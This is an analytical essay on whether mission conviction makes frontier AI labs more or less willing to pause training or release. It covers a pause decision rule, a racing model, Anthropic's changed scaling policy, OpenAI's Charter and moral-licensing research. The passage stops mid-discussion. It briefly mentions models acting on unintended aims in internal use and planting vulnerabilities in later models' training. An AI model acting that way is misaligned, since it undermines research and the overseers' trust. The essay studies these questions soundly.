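# How belief in the mission affects AI labs' willingness to pause or halt deployments

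## What counts as a pause, and what people in AI labs believe

Frontier AI labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable AI systems. All three describe their work as a mission on behalf of humanity, and many of their employees think advanced AI could do enormous good and also end in catastrophe. An internal safety objection is a warning from inside a lab that the lab should not yet train, use or release a system. Mission conviction is an organization's strong, shared belief that its purpose is morally important and that its success serves that purpose.

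No study inside an AI lab has measured whether belief in the mission makes the lab more or less likely to act on an internal safety objection, so the question remains open. The evidence comes from psychology experiments, surveys of employees in other industries, the history of other committed organizations, and a few documented decisions at AI labs.

### What stops in a pause

A pause is a decision to delay or stop training, internal use or release because of safety. These acts differ greatly in cost, and the news that a lab "paused" means little until one knows what stopped:

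- Training: the lab postpones or interrupts the run that produces a new model, so the more capable system does not yet exist.
- Internal use: the model exists, but the lab's own staff stop working with it.
- General release: customers do not get the model, though employees may go on using it.
- A product already on the market: the lab withdraws it or restores an earlier version, which engineers call a rollback.

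Delaying a model's release does not address the dangers of using it in-house, which are greater than they once were. In the prospectus for its initial public offering, published in October 2026, Anthropic told investors that its models "write a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly perform its research, including safety research (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic added that misaligned behavior in internal use, meaning a model acting on aims its developers did not intend, could undermine that work or plant vulnerabilities in the training of later models.

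To count as a pause, a delay must also happen "because of safety." A lab may instead miss a launch date because it lacks computing power or because a government has stepped in. On June 12, 2026, the US federal government ordered the suspension of Anthropic's two most powerful models. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary from that month, points out that outsiders could hardly tell this apart from a pause the company had chosen, since the models became unavailable either way. The commentary reserves the term "governed pause" for a decision about building the next model, and questions whether anyone would notice a company making one. Often nobody would, because postponing a training run doesn't disrupt service for customers, so the public record probably overrepresents delayed releases and rollbacks relative to halts in training.

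### From a worry to a decision

Four things have to happen for an objection to stop work at an AI lab: someone notices a problem, that person reports it, somebody with authority over the work takes the warning seriously, and the decision to stop holds despite pressure from customers, investors and rivals.

Belief in the mission can affect each step, and can matter even before anyone objects. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides formal risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Deployment decisions fall under evaluation, but organizations choose their criteria for acceptable risk during planning. People who are sure of the mission may therefore have set those criteria, strict or lenient, long before an engineer brings a worrying test result to a manager.

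A lasting pause requires every step to succeed, so the chances multiply. In a made-up example where each step succeeds 60% of the time, about 13% of real problems lead to a pause that holds (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.13). If conviction made staff much better at noticing problems and speaking up, at 90% each, but made leaders worse at hearing warnings and holding firm, at 40% each, the result would still be about 13% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 ≈ 0.13). Conviction would have greatly changed how the lab handles warnings without changing how often it pauses. A count of pauses therefore can't show on its own how conviction affects a lab, and findings about who speaks up don't show whether leaders listen.

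### Three beliefs inside one mission

The word "mission" covers three separate beliefs: that AI could be catastrophic, that AI will bring great benefits, and that advanced AI is safer if this lab leads than if its rivals do (the comparative-safety belief). Many people at the labs hold all three, but they bear on a pause differently. Fear of catastrophe is a reason to stop, since a delay does little harm compared with an irreversible disaster. Expected benefits are a reason to keep going, because if AI will cure diseases, a year's delay means more people suffer or die from them. The comparative-safety belief makes stopping itself look dangerous, because a less careful rival may take the lead.

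OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In it, OpenAI promised to spread the benefits of AGI broadly, but feared that the last stage of development would become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It also held that it had to be at the cutting edge, because policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. Yet it promised that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it, typically once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. On this wording, OpenAI needs to stay ahead only of rivals that it judges to be careless.

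OpenAI's emphasis has since moved toward benefits. Fortune (2026) counted six changes to the wording of the mission statement across nine of the company's US tax filings, and the last change removed every reference to safety. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the remaining text, one sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Tax filings are weak evidence of what people believe. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) is better evidence, since Sam Altman runs the company. Altman begins with widespread flourishing and defends "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing systems step by step so that society can adapt to each level of capability. On that view, a release is partly a safety measure, and withholding one carries safety risks. Altman does expect periods in which OpenAI and others must solve serious safety problems before going further.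 He also writes that no lab can ensure a good future alone, which is a much more modest claim than the full comparative-safety belief.

At Anthropic the fear of catastrophe is much more explicit. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) stated that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to be robustly helpful, honest and harmless, and it sketched three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques largely suffice. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, safety is essentially unsolvable and very advanced AI must not be built. Anthropic wrote that if the pessimistic scenario is close to the truth, the right course could be to halt AI progress while safety research continues. It added that the signs might be hard to spot, so it should act as if it may be in such a world until it has sufficient evidence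 otherwise.

Taken alone, that is a strong reason to stop, but the same essay also gives research reasons for staying at the frontier: some serious dangers may appear only in near-human-level systems, some safety methods work only on large models, and too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind everyone else's. Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world* adds the "race to the top", the strategy of raising industry safety standards by competing. Anthropic states the comparative-safety belief most plainly in a passage quoted by kouteiheika, a commenter on the forum Hacker News. It calls its position a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to others. The commenter quoted the passage to reject it, and thought the real risk was that the rich and powerful would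 monopolize the technology.

The essay gives no rule for when danger should outweigh position, but Anthropic promised one in it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, followed in September 2023.

Google DeepMind leads with benefits and describes AI as potentially "one of the most important and beneficial technologies ever invented". The text accompanying its short film *Finding humour in AI* gives the lab's mission as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity, and commits the lab to act as "responsible pioneers". Pioneers go first, so the phrase suggests a trace of the comparative-safety belief. The mission sentence doesn't mention catastrophe, but the lab's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Anthropic's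 chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed it.

Companies write mission statements partly for outsiders, and staff may believe something else. Some people at Anthropic clearly do believe that AI could be catastrophic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote in September 2026 that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within a decade, Fortune (2026) reported. Hubinger believed the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. These are individual statements from people who chose to speak publicly.

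Signatures give a rougher but wider picture. In July 2026, more than 1,200 lab employees, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A count by Andrew Trask, based on staff totals from LinkedIn, puts the signers at 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI lab (reprinted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The order of the labs fits their mission statements. It may also reflect how safe employees felt signing, since 267 of the 1,134 signers in a first-day copy of the list were anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*).

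Lab employees' willingness to sign a statement depends heavily on what it demands. An October 2025 statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was scientific consensus on safety and public support. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that only six current Anthropic employees, five from Google DeepMind and four from OpenAI had signed it, and none of the three labs' leaders had. It seems that far more people at these labs want the option to pause than want to use it, though events in the intervening months may also have changed minds.

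### Two hypotheses and their rivals

One hypothesis is that conviction makes labs heed warnings. People who think the stakes are enormous should be the last to wave away a sign of danger. The other is that conviction makes labs discount warnings, because people who are sure their success is good for the world find it hard to see that success as the hazard. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, leans toward the second view in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), where she speaks of a Silicon Valley bubble whose members really think their work is for humanity's good. The hypotheses part ways at every step:

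| Step | If conviction makes labs heed warnings | If conviction makes labs discount warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Staff search harder for danger and find it earlier | Staff trust their own lab's care and read bad results as flukes |
| Speaking | Staff object openly, from duty to the mission | Staff keep quiet to protect the mission |
| Hearing | Leaders let the evidence change the schedule | Leaders want stronger proof for stopping than for going on |
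| Holding | The lab accepts lost revenue or a lost lead | The lab resumes, or loosens its own rule, once a rival moves |

Kreps also says the real test comes when public benefit requires sacrifice, and this applies to pauses. A delay that requires no sacrifice from a lab is compatible with either column.

Even a costly decision may have explanations other than belief in the mission, most obviously money. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reported that Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to cloud computing and equipment leases, some of it in minimum payments due regardless of demand. Such commitments give a company reason to keep releasing products whatever its staff believe.

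Competition is harder to separate from belief. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) treats the race as a collective action problem, in which every lab would gain if all cooperated but each expects to gain by defecting. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) found AI leaders increasingly agreeing that no lab can slow down alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz drew the same conclusion from Anthropic's prospectus, writing that the company will not slow down by itself. Someone who sincerely believes the world is safer with their lab in front would say "we cannot stop alone", but so would a manager who cares only about market share. The two should differ when the leading rival is more careful than their own lab, because the believer could then accept losing, as OpenAI's Charter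 promises, while the manager would still want to win.

Regulation can halt a lab that has no conviction, as the June 2026 order could have. Differences in the severity of the risk also confuse comparisons. If the labs with the most worried staff also build the most capable models and test them hardest, they will find more alarming results, and they might pause more often because the hazards are worse. A fair test would compare how labs with different degrees of conviction respond to equally serious warnings. Nobody can run that comparison statistically, because there are only a handful of frontier labs and they differ in money, competition and regulation.

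### Reading the psychological evidence

Psychologists can at least measure the attitudes separately. Organizational identification is how far people define themselves by their membership of an organization. A standard questionnaire, published by Fred Mael and Blake Ashforth in 1992, measures it by how far people agree with six statements, such as that criticism of the organization feels like a personal insult, or that they usually say "we" when they talk about it. The psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues measure moral conviction by asking how far a person's position on an issue reflects core moral beliefs. Neither scale measures mission conviction exactly, because an engineer may feel intensely that AI risk is a moral matter but care little for her employer, or may be loyal to her employer for reasons that aren't moral.

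Survey studies usually report a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Suppose identification and willingness to report a safety problem correlate at r = 0.3 in a large workforce, and both scores follow a bell curve. About 60 of every 100 employees in the upper half for identification would then also be in the upper half for willingness to report, compared with about 40 of every 100 in the lower half for identification. The tendency would be real but have many exceptions, and the two scores would share 9% of their variation (r squared).

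Experiments more often report a standardized difference, d, which is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores within a group). For example, if volunteers who first read about a company's noble purpose would delay a risky launch by 25 days on average and a control group by 20, with a standard deviation of 10 days in each group, then d = 5/10 = 0.5. If the delays also follow a bell curve, the average volunteer who read about the purpose would choose a longer delay than about 69% of the control group. The statistic g is d corrected for small samples, and with 20 people per group it would be 0.49.

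If researchers assign people to the groups at random, a difference like this can show causation, though only among volunteers with nothing at stake. A correlation from a real workplace doesn't show which factor causes the other. For example, employees may come to identify with the company because they reported problems and saw their managers act on them.

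## The argument that a safer lab should not stop

A lab can override an internal safety objection without any of the biases that psychologists study. Its leaders may agree that their model is dangerous and still think stopping would be worse, because of what a rival would do in the meantime. The comparative-safety belief then becomes an argument:

1. Someone will build advanced AI soon, whatever this lab does.
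2. This lab's model is less dangerous than a rival's would be.
3. A pause hands a rival the lead.
4. So a pause raises the total risk.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises alone. A pause makes it more likely, but not certain, that a rival takes the lead, and if the lab stays in front, the delay gives it a safer model. Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how much it adds to the risk of losing the lead and how much safer it makes the model.

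### A rule for when to pause

Let r be the risk of catastrophe if the lab proceeds, and s the risk from its own model after a pause that it spends on safety work. Let q be the chance that the pause gives a rival the lead, and t the risk if that rival leads. A lab that cares only about avoiding catastrophe should pause if

(1 − q)s + qt < r

The left side averages the risk over the two ways a pause can turn out, with the lab either keeping its lead with a safer model or falling behind a rival. If, to use invented numbers, r = 5%, s = 2% and q = 0.5, pausing carries a risk of 1% plus half of t, so the two choices are equally risky when t = 8%. A lab that estimates its rival's risk at 6% calculates a 4% risk from pausing and pauses, while a lab that estimates it at 10% calculates a 6% risk and proceeds.

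The lab that pauses in this example also believes it is safer than its rival (5% against 6%), so being safer isn't enough to justify going on. Rearranging the rule shows that a lab should proceed only if t exceeds r by more than (r − s)(1 − q)/q, which is three percentage points here. That margin is zero only when q = 1, meaning that the lab is certain to lose its lead if it pauses.

The length of a pause matters mainly because it affects q. If a two-week delay gives a rival a 10% chance of taking the lead, the lab should refuse to wait only if the rival's risk is above 32%. If a year's delay gives the rival a 90% chance, that threshold falls to about 5.3%. The argument is therefore strong against a long pause by one lab but weak against a short one, although a lab in a hurry could use it against both.

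Self-flattery can easily reverse the answer. With s and q as before and t at 10%, pausing carries a risk of 6%, so a lab whose true r is 7% should pause. But if its staff trust their own care a little too much and believe that r is 5%, they will continue, thinking they are reducing the danger. Overestimating a rival's recklessness or speed also favors continuing. A lab can make the opposite mistake too. If its true r is 5% but it fears 7%, it will stop when, by this rule, it should have continued. Mission conviction could produce either error, since it includes both fear of the technology and trust in the people building it.

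The rule leaves out the benefits that a delay postpones, and it treats the rival's risk as fixed, though a rival might also slow down or adopt safety methods that the pausing lab publishes. It also assumes that a lab that proceeds will keep its lead. If there is a 20% chance that the rival gets ahead anyway, proceeding carries a risk of 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 10% = 6%, the same as pausing. A lab that is unsure of keeping its lead therefore gives up less by pausing.

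### Why enmity makes a race more dangerous

The rule treats the rival's behavior as fixed, but in a race each side reacts to the other. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), where several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. More safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

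The teams' goals depend on a parameter that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman call enmity, e. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins as long as there is no disaster, while a team with e = 1 dislikes a rival's safe success as much as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead by Δ and has safety level x. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below x − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects x(1 − e), where e measures how much the teams hate to see each other win. The runner-up gains nothing by overtaking as long as x is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level, or full safety if Δ/e is above 1. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance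 of disaster is 80%. With e = 0.4 the chance falls to 50%, and with e at 0.2 or below it falls to zero. These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts, but they show that greater enmity between teams leads the winner to take more risk.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger can increase when there are more teams and, more surprisingly, when teams have more information about capabilities. If teams know exactly how close the race is, they know how much safety they must give up to win.

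Enmity measures how much a team would dislike a rival's *success*, whereas the comparative-safety belief is mostly a fear of a rival's failure. The difference matters a great deal in the model because the runner-up has to take more risk than the leader to overtake it, so a runner-up that cares only about accidents never has a reason to race. It must also believe that the wrong people would control a well-behaved AI. People at the labs often have both worries, and a strong sense that the benefits of AI depend on "us" winning would act as enmity even among people who feel no hostility.

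Still, the model can't show whether a safer lab should keep going. In the model, every team gives up the same amount of speed for a given amount of safety, but the comparative-safety argument depends on one lab being better at safety than others. The model is also purely theoretical, so it describes how belief could raise risk but provides no evidence that this has happened.

### How Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

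Anthropic has had to apply this reasoning to a written promise to pause. Its first RSP, of September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes the company's promise, which covered both training and release, to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models advanced faster than its ability to follow the matching safety procedures.

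Anthropic's original promise made little allowance for rivals. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research group GovAI, that the 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, of October 2024, had a much wider exception, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. The executive summary of the May 2025 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still included "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerously capable models without adequate safeguards.

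Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, no longer contains it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others moved ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of AI development, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. These are the second and third premises of the argument, almost word for word. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

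Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was blunter. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, he said that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He denied that this was a U-turn. He also argued that Anthropic adds no extra risk by continuing if others are going ahead anyway.

That last claim differs from the comparative-safety argument, which is that a pause makes the world more dangerous. Kaplan claims only that a pause makes it no safer, because rivals' models already impose the same danger. Anthropic calls such reasoning marginal risk analysis. If it plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects part of the board, to explicitly approve the risk report. The reasoning fits a lab in the middle of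 the field much better than a lab in front. A leader's newest model can do things that no rival's can, so its dangers are not already in the world. Mowshowitz thought in April 2026 that Anthropic was arguably in the lead.

Anthropic kept some promises to delay, in an appendix on competitors. They fit the decision rule closely:

| Situation | In terms of the rule | What Anthropic undertakes |
|---|---|---|
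| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | q is low | Delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | t is low | Delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their overall protection |
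| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | s can fall cheaply | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| Rivals are close behind and can't show that they are careful | q and t are high or unknown | No commitment to delay |

The "highly capable" condition is hard to meet. In version 3.0, it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

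The conditions are consistent with sincere comparative-safety reasoning, since a company that cared only about market share would have no reason to stop while it was winning. But Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, so it has no obligation to delay in the ordinary case of a close race with uncertain rivals. Williams and Freund describe the shift as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strict safeguards that it might relax if rivals were lax, and it now begins with weaker safeguards that it tightens if rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

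Anthropic has since softened the wording. The July 2026 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* includes a sentence, added in April, saying the company "would strongly consider pausing" development or deployment even in cases the appendix does not cover. Anthropic describes the April revisions as mostly clarifications in its list of changes.

### Pressure not to see the danger

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite and defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), mainly as a repair of design flaws. Under the old policy, if Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher danger thresholds, it would probably have had to stop or slow down for a long time. He wrote of "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track. He did not think the company had made unreasonable calls, but he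 wanted the pressure gone.

This is unusually direct testimony about noticing a problem, which is the first step toward a pause. If finding a danger means stopping, and people believe stopping would be bad for the world, even conscientious people have a motive not to find it. The testimony comes from one person, who was arguing for the change, so it can't show how common the pressure was. It does suggest that a strict pause rule works badly when people strongly believe their lab is safer than its competitors. Anthropic dealt with the conflict by dropping the rule. It could instead have kept the rule and given the assessment to people who didn't share the belief or had no stake in the answer.

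A related problem is that nobody can measure r very well. Anthropic (2026), in its announcement of version 3.0, describes a "zone of ambiguity" around biological weapons. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can't make a strong case that the risk is low, but the results aren't strong evidence that the risk is high either. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low, and more than nine months later, after considerable effort that included a randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The answer in the worked example depended on whether r was 5% or 7%. If researchers can't tell low from high, they can't tell 5% from 7%, and the answer will depend on whose judgment the lab trusts.

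Karnofsky also explains why he wouldn't use a pause to sound an alarm. Because the evidence is so ambiguous, he expects that pausing would make Anthropic look deluded and make it easier for rivals to raise money and recruit. He also thinks the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw. That is a fair point about bargaining, but a lab that follows it always has a reason to get further ahead first and no way to tell when to make the offer. Karnofsky accepts that pausing alone could be right in some circumstances, which he describes in a private document, but he has little confidence that he could turn them into a reliable commitment. He also doesn't believe that any frontier company would slow down significantly by itself because of a policy like this.

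### OpenAI's promise to stand aside

In its 2018 Charter, which the Emerging Technology Observatory reproduces in its collection of AI governance documents, OpenAI took a different approach to the same problem. It promised that if a careful rival came close to AGI first, it would stop competing and help that rival win. Under the rule, this is a case where t is low and the rival is likely to lead whatever OpenAI does, so racing it would only add danger. The promise goes further than anything in Anthropic's appendix, which commits Anthropic to being as careful as careful rivals.

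OpenAI could also avoid acting on this promise without breaking it, because OpenAI itself would have decided whether another project was value-aligned, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. People who believe strongly that AI is safest in their own hands will seldom consider a rival value-aligned.

The clause's present status is unclear, and it would be unwise to count on it. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) compared the Charter with the principles Altman published in April 2026 and reported that OpenAI will no longer step aside for a safer project. But leaving the promise out of a new document doesn't formally withdraw it. That same month, Willison (2026) still turned to the 2018 Charter for the meaning of AGI when tracing OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

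Altman has warned of the temptation behind the comparative-safety belief. In a blog post quoted by Euronews, he wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the remedy is to share the technology so that nobody holds the ring. Sharing addresses the fear that one company will control AI, but it does little about accidents and gives a lab no reason to pause.

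### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

The angriest criticism of version 3.0 concerned trust. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound them to the mast, as Ulysses was bound to keep him from steering toward the Sirens. Mowshowitz also reproduces an exchange in which Evan Hubinger scolded a critic for doubting that the policy made clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger later replied that he had only said where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* answered that nobody has committed to pausing if they can change the commitment at any time.

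Some people inside Anthropic largely accept the complaint. Karnofsky wrote that the company was responsible for the impression that it had made a binding promise. Drake Thomas, another employee, agreed that the early text and many staff statements made the commitments look more ironclad than they were. He said this reflected poor judgment and deserved criticism, and that the RSP had played some part in recruiting safety-minded people. If so, the pledge helped build the conviction that later became a reason for dropping it.

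The best reply is that keeping the pledge might have been worse. Williams and Freund describe three options. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, in which case it would have lost its position at the frontier. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause, which would have given it an incentive to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the commitment openly and offer more transparency in exchange. Williams and Freund prefer the third option, and they had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause. Even Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, though he believed that people who break promises should still be held accountable.

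Williams and Freund nevertheless think that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because the old pledge would have made doing so embarrassing. Their reasoning about incentives seems right to me, though no one can observe how the company would have behaved under the old pledge.

### An argument open to every lab

A deeper weakness of the comparative-safety argument is that any lab can use it. Suppose two labs each put their own risk at 5% and the other's at 10%, with s = 2% and q = 0.5 as before. Each calculates that pausing carries a 6% risk, compared with 5% for proceeding, so each proceeds. At most one can be right about which is safer. If both had paused for the same length of time, neither would have lost ground to the other, and the risk would have been 2%. Careful reasoning inside each lab doesn't prevent this, because the error is in the assumption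 that one's own lab is safer, which is flattering and which neither lab can test.

This pattern appears to extend beyond Anthropic. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the chief executives of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. The journalist Garrison Lovely, whom Mowshowitz quotes, worried about Anthropic because a company that thinks its own presence improves the race "can never decide not to race". That is slightly too strong, since Anthropic's appendix describes cases in which it would delay, but it is a fair account of where the reasoning leads in a close race.

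Karnofsky replies that the two-lab example doesn't fit today's race, which he denies is a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a pause by anyone else as an opportunity and would not reciprocate. But his reply depends on his judgment of rivals' characters, and he works for one of the competing labs.

Critics answer that a company which says only regulation can solve the problem should fight for regulation. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was doing less than its own argument called for. A commenter named I.M.J. McInnis told Karnofsky that political will depends partly on the labs, and that Amodei could create some by saying publicly that a pause is possible and desirable. Amodei has since moved partly in this direction, arguing in a 2026 essay that transparency laws were no longer enough and calling for binding rules modeled on the US Federal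 Aviation Administration, with technical testing of frontier models. Delays under such rules would apply to every lab, so none would gain the lead from them. The proposal is not a call for a pause, however.

### The missing counterfactual

To know whether a lab was right not to stop, one would have to know what its rivals would have done if it had, which nobody can observe. Karnofsky concedes that it is very hard for Anthropic to know even how well competitors manage their risks now, or how capable their unreleased models are. He gives this as a reason to avoid firm promises about competitors, and regards the ones in the appendix mostly as a signal of intentions. The same ignorance undermines the case for proceeding, because a lab that can't tell how careful its rivals are can't tell whether they are careless enough to justify racing them.

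Anthropic's race to the top is an attempt to escape this trap by changing t. If a safety-focused lab at the frontier raises its rivals' standards, it lowers their risk as well as its own, and it would lose that influence if it lost the lead. Some evidence supports this. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the first RSP, and Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have followed in all. But the timing alone doesn't show that Anthropic caused the others to act, and Dubach observes in *Two Anthropics* that shared regulatory pressure could also explain why the labs' frameworks came to resemble each other. If rivals do copy Anthropic, they can also follow it when it loosens its commitments. Williams and Freund worry that others will treat version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own pledges without adding anything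 in return.

Amodei defended the strategy at length in October 2026, in an exchange with the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces. Calvin's complaints included the abandoned pause commitment, massive spending on computing power to speed up AI research, and a remark from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied that much of this followed from the race to the top, which the company had pursued for years and which he thinks works far better when the company is at the frontier. He said the changes to the RSP were necessary for flexibility, but conceded that some other episodes, including the remark about second place, could have gone better.

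His main evidence was a list of things Anthropic had done for safety at a commercial cost. It included support for California's AI transparency law and for export controls, strict filters against biological misuse, a clash with the US Department of War and a delay to its Mythos model. Mowshowitz agreed that these were expensive, though he suspected that other considerations had forced the company to act in several cases.

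The list is good evidence that Anthropic will give up money for safety, which many critics doubt, but it is weaker evidence that the company would pause. A company can lobby for a law, filter dangerous questions and turn away customers while staying at the front of the race, and on Amodei's own theory it must stay there for those sacrifices to make a difference. Only one item on the list, the Mythos delay, involved holding back a model. The harder test is whether a lab would stop if it expected a less careful rival to overtake it as a result. A lab that accepted the comparative-safety argument would believe it was right to keep going.

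## How a sense of doing good affects respect for rules

People can break a safety rule because they feel that they are good people doing good work and that the rule was written for someone else, even if they never think about rivals. Researchers have described three versions of this. In moral licensing, people behave less well after doing, or being associated with, something good. In the moral mandate effect, they judge a decision by whether it reached the morally desired outcome, with little regard for whether the procedure was fair. The "NGO halo" is an exaggerated belief, inside a charity or other non-governmental organization, in how good its mission, morals and people are.

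All three would help explain why a lab that believes strongly in its mission might discount warnings, but the evidence for them is uneven, and some of it suggests the opposite.

### Moral licensing

The idea took hold with a 2001 experiment by Benoît Monin and Dale Miller. Participants who had a chance to reject openly prejudiced statements later made more discriminatory choices in an imaginary hiring task than those who did not. Some psychologists explain such results as moral credit, in which people feel that a good deed offsets a later bad one. Others say the good deed serves as a credential that makes the later act seem less wrong. For example, a manager who has just objected to racist remarks may prefer a White applicant over an equally qualified Black one and still think of himself as unprejudiced. Similarly, after months of safety research, a team at an AI lab might feel that it had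 earned a shortcut, or might not see the shortcut as careless because it considers itself careful.

Blanken and colleagues pooled 91 studies in 2015 and estimated that doing a good deed worsens later behavior by 0.31 standard deviations (d = 0.31). If behavior follows a bell curve, the average person who has done a good deed would behave worse than about 62% of people who haven't. But pooling published studies tends to overstate an effect, because journals publish striking results more readily than null ones, and a small study needs a large effect to look striking.

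Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, corrected a later collection of these experiments for publication bias in two ways. In the first, they plotted each study's effect against its standard error, a measure of imprecision, and estimated the effect in a perfectly precise study. This gave d = −0.05, or no licensing. In the second, they estimated how much less often non-significant results get published and adjusted for the missing ones, which gave d = 0.18. They thought the first figure might be too low and the second too high.

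Attempts to repeat the experiments have found a much smaller effect or no consistent one. Monin and Miller's original effect was d = 0.87, but a replication across many laboratories with 3,134 participants found d = 0.15. Xiao and colleagues also attempted a replication in *Licensing via Credentials* (2024) and found "no support for a consistent moral credential effect", according to FORRT's *Moral credentials and the expression of prejudice*, an entry in an online atlas of replications.

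In the broadest test, reported in *Moral Licensing* (2024), Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues drew studies at random from the literature and reran them online with two and a half times as many participants. Licensing had appeared in 73% of the original findings, but it appeared in only 2 of 25 in the reruns, and one of those was marginal. Another 5 showed the opposite pattern, moral consistency, in which one good act leads to another. The remaining 18 showed neither.

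Online experiments may be poorly suited to detecting moral licensing, however. In *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) compared 115 experiments with 21,770 participants by whether anybody could see what participants did. After correction for publication bias, the effect was g = 0.51 with an observer and −0.01 without one. The data favored the existence of an effect by about nine to one when participants were observed, and its absence by about the same ratio when they were not.

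Rotella and colleagues attribute this to reputation. Someone who has already shown others that she is decent can behave slightly worse and keep their good opinion, but a person alone at a keyboard has no audience. The explanation is plausible, but the figure for observed participants comes from only 11 effects and 546 people. The comparison is also correlational, because it is between experiments that differed in other ways.

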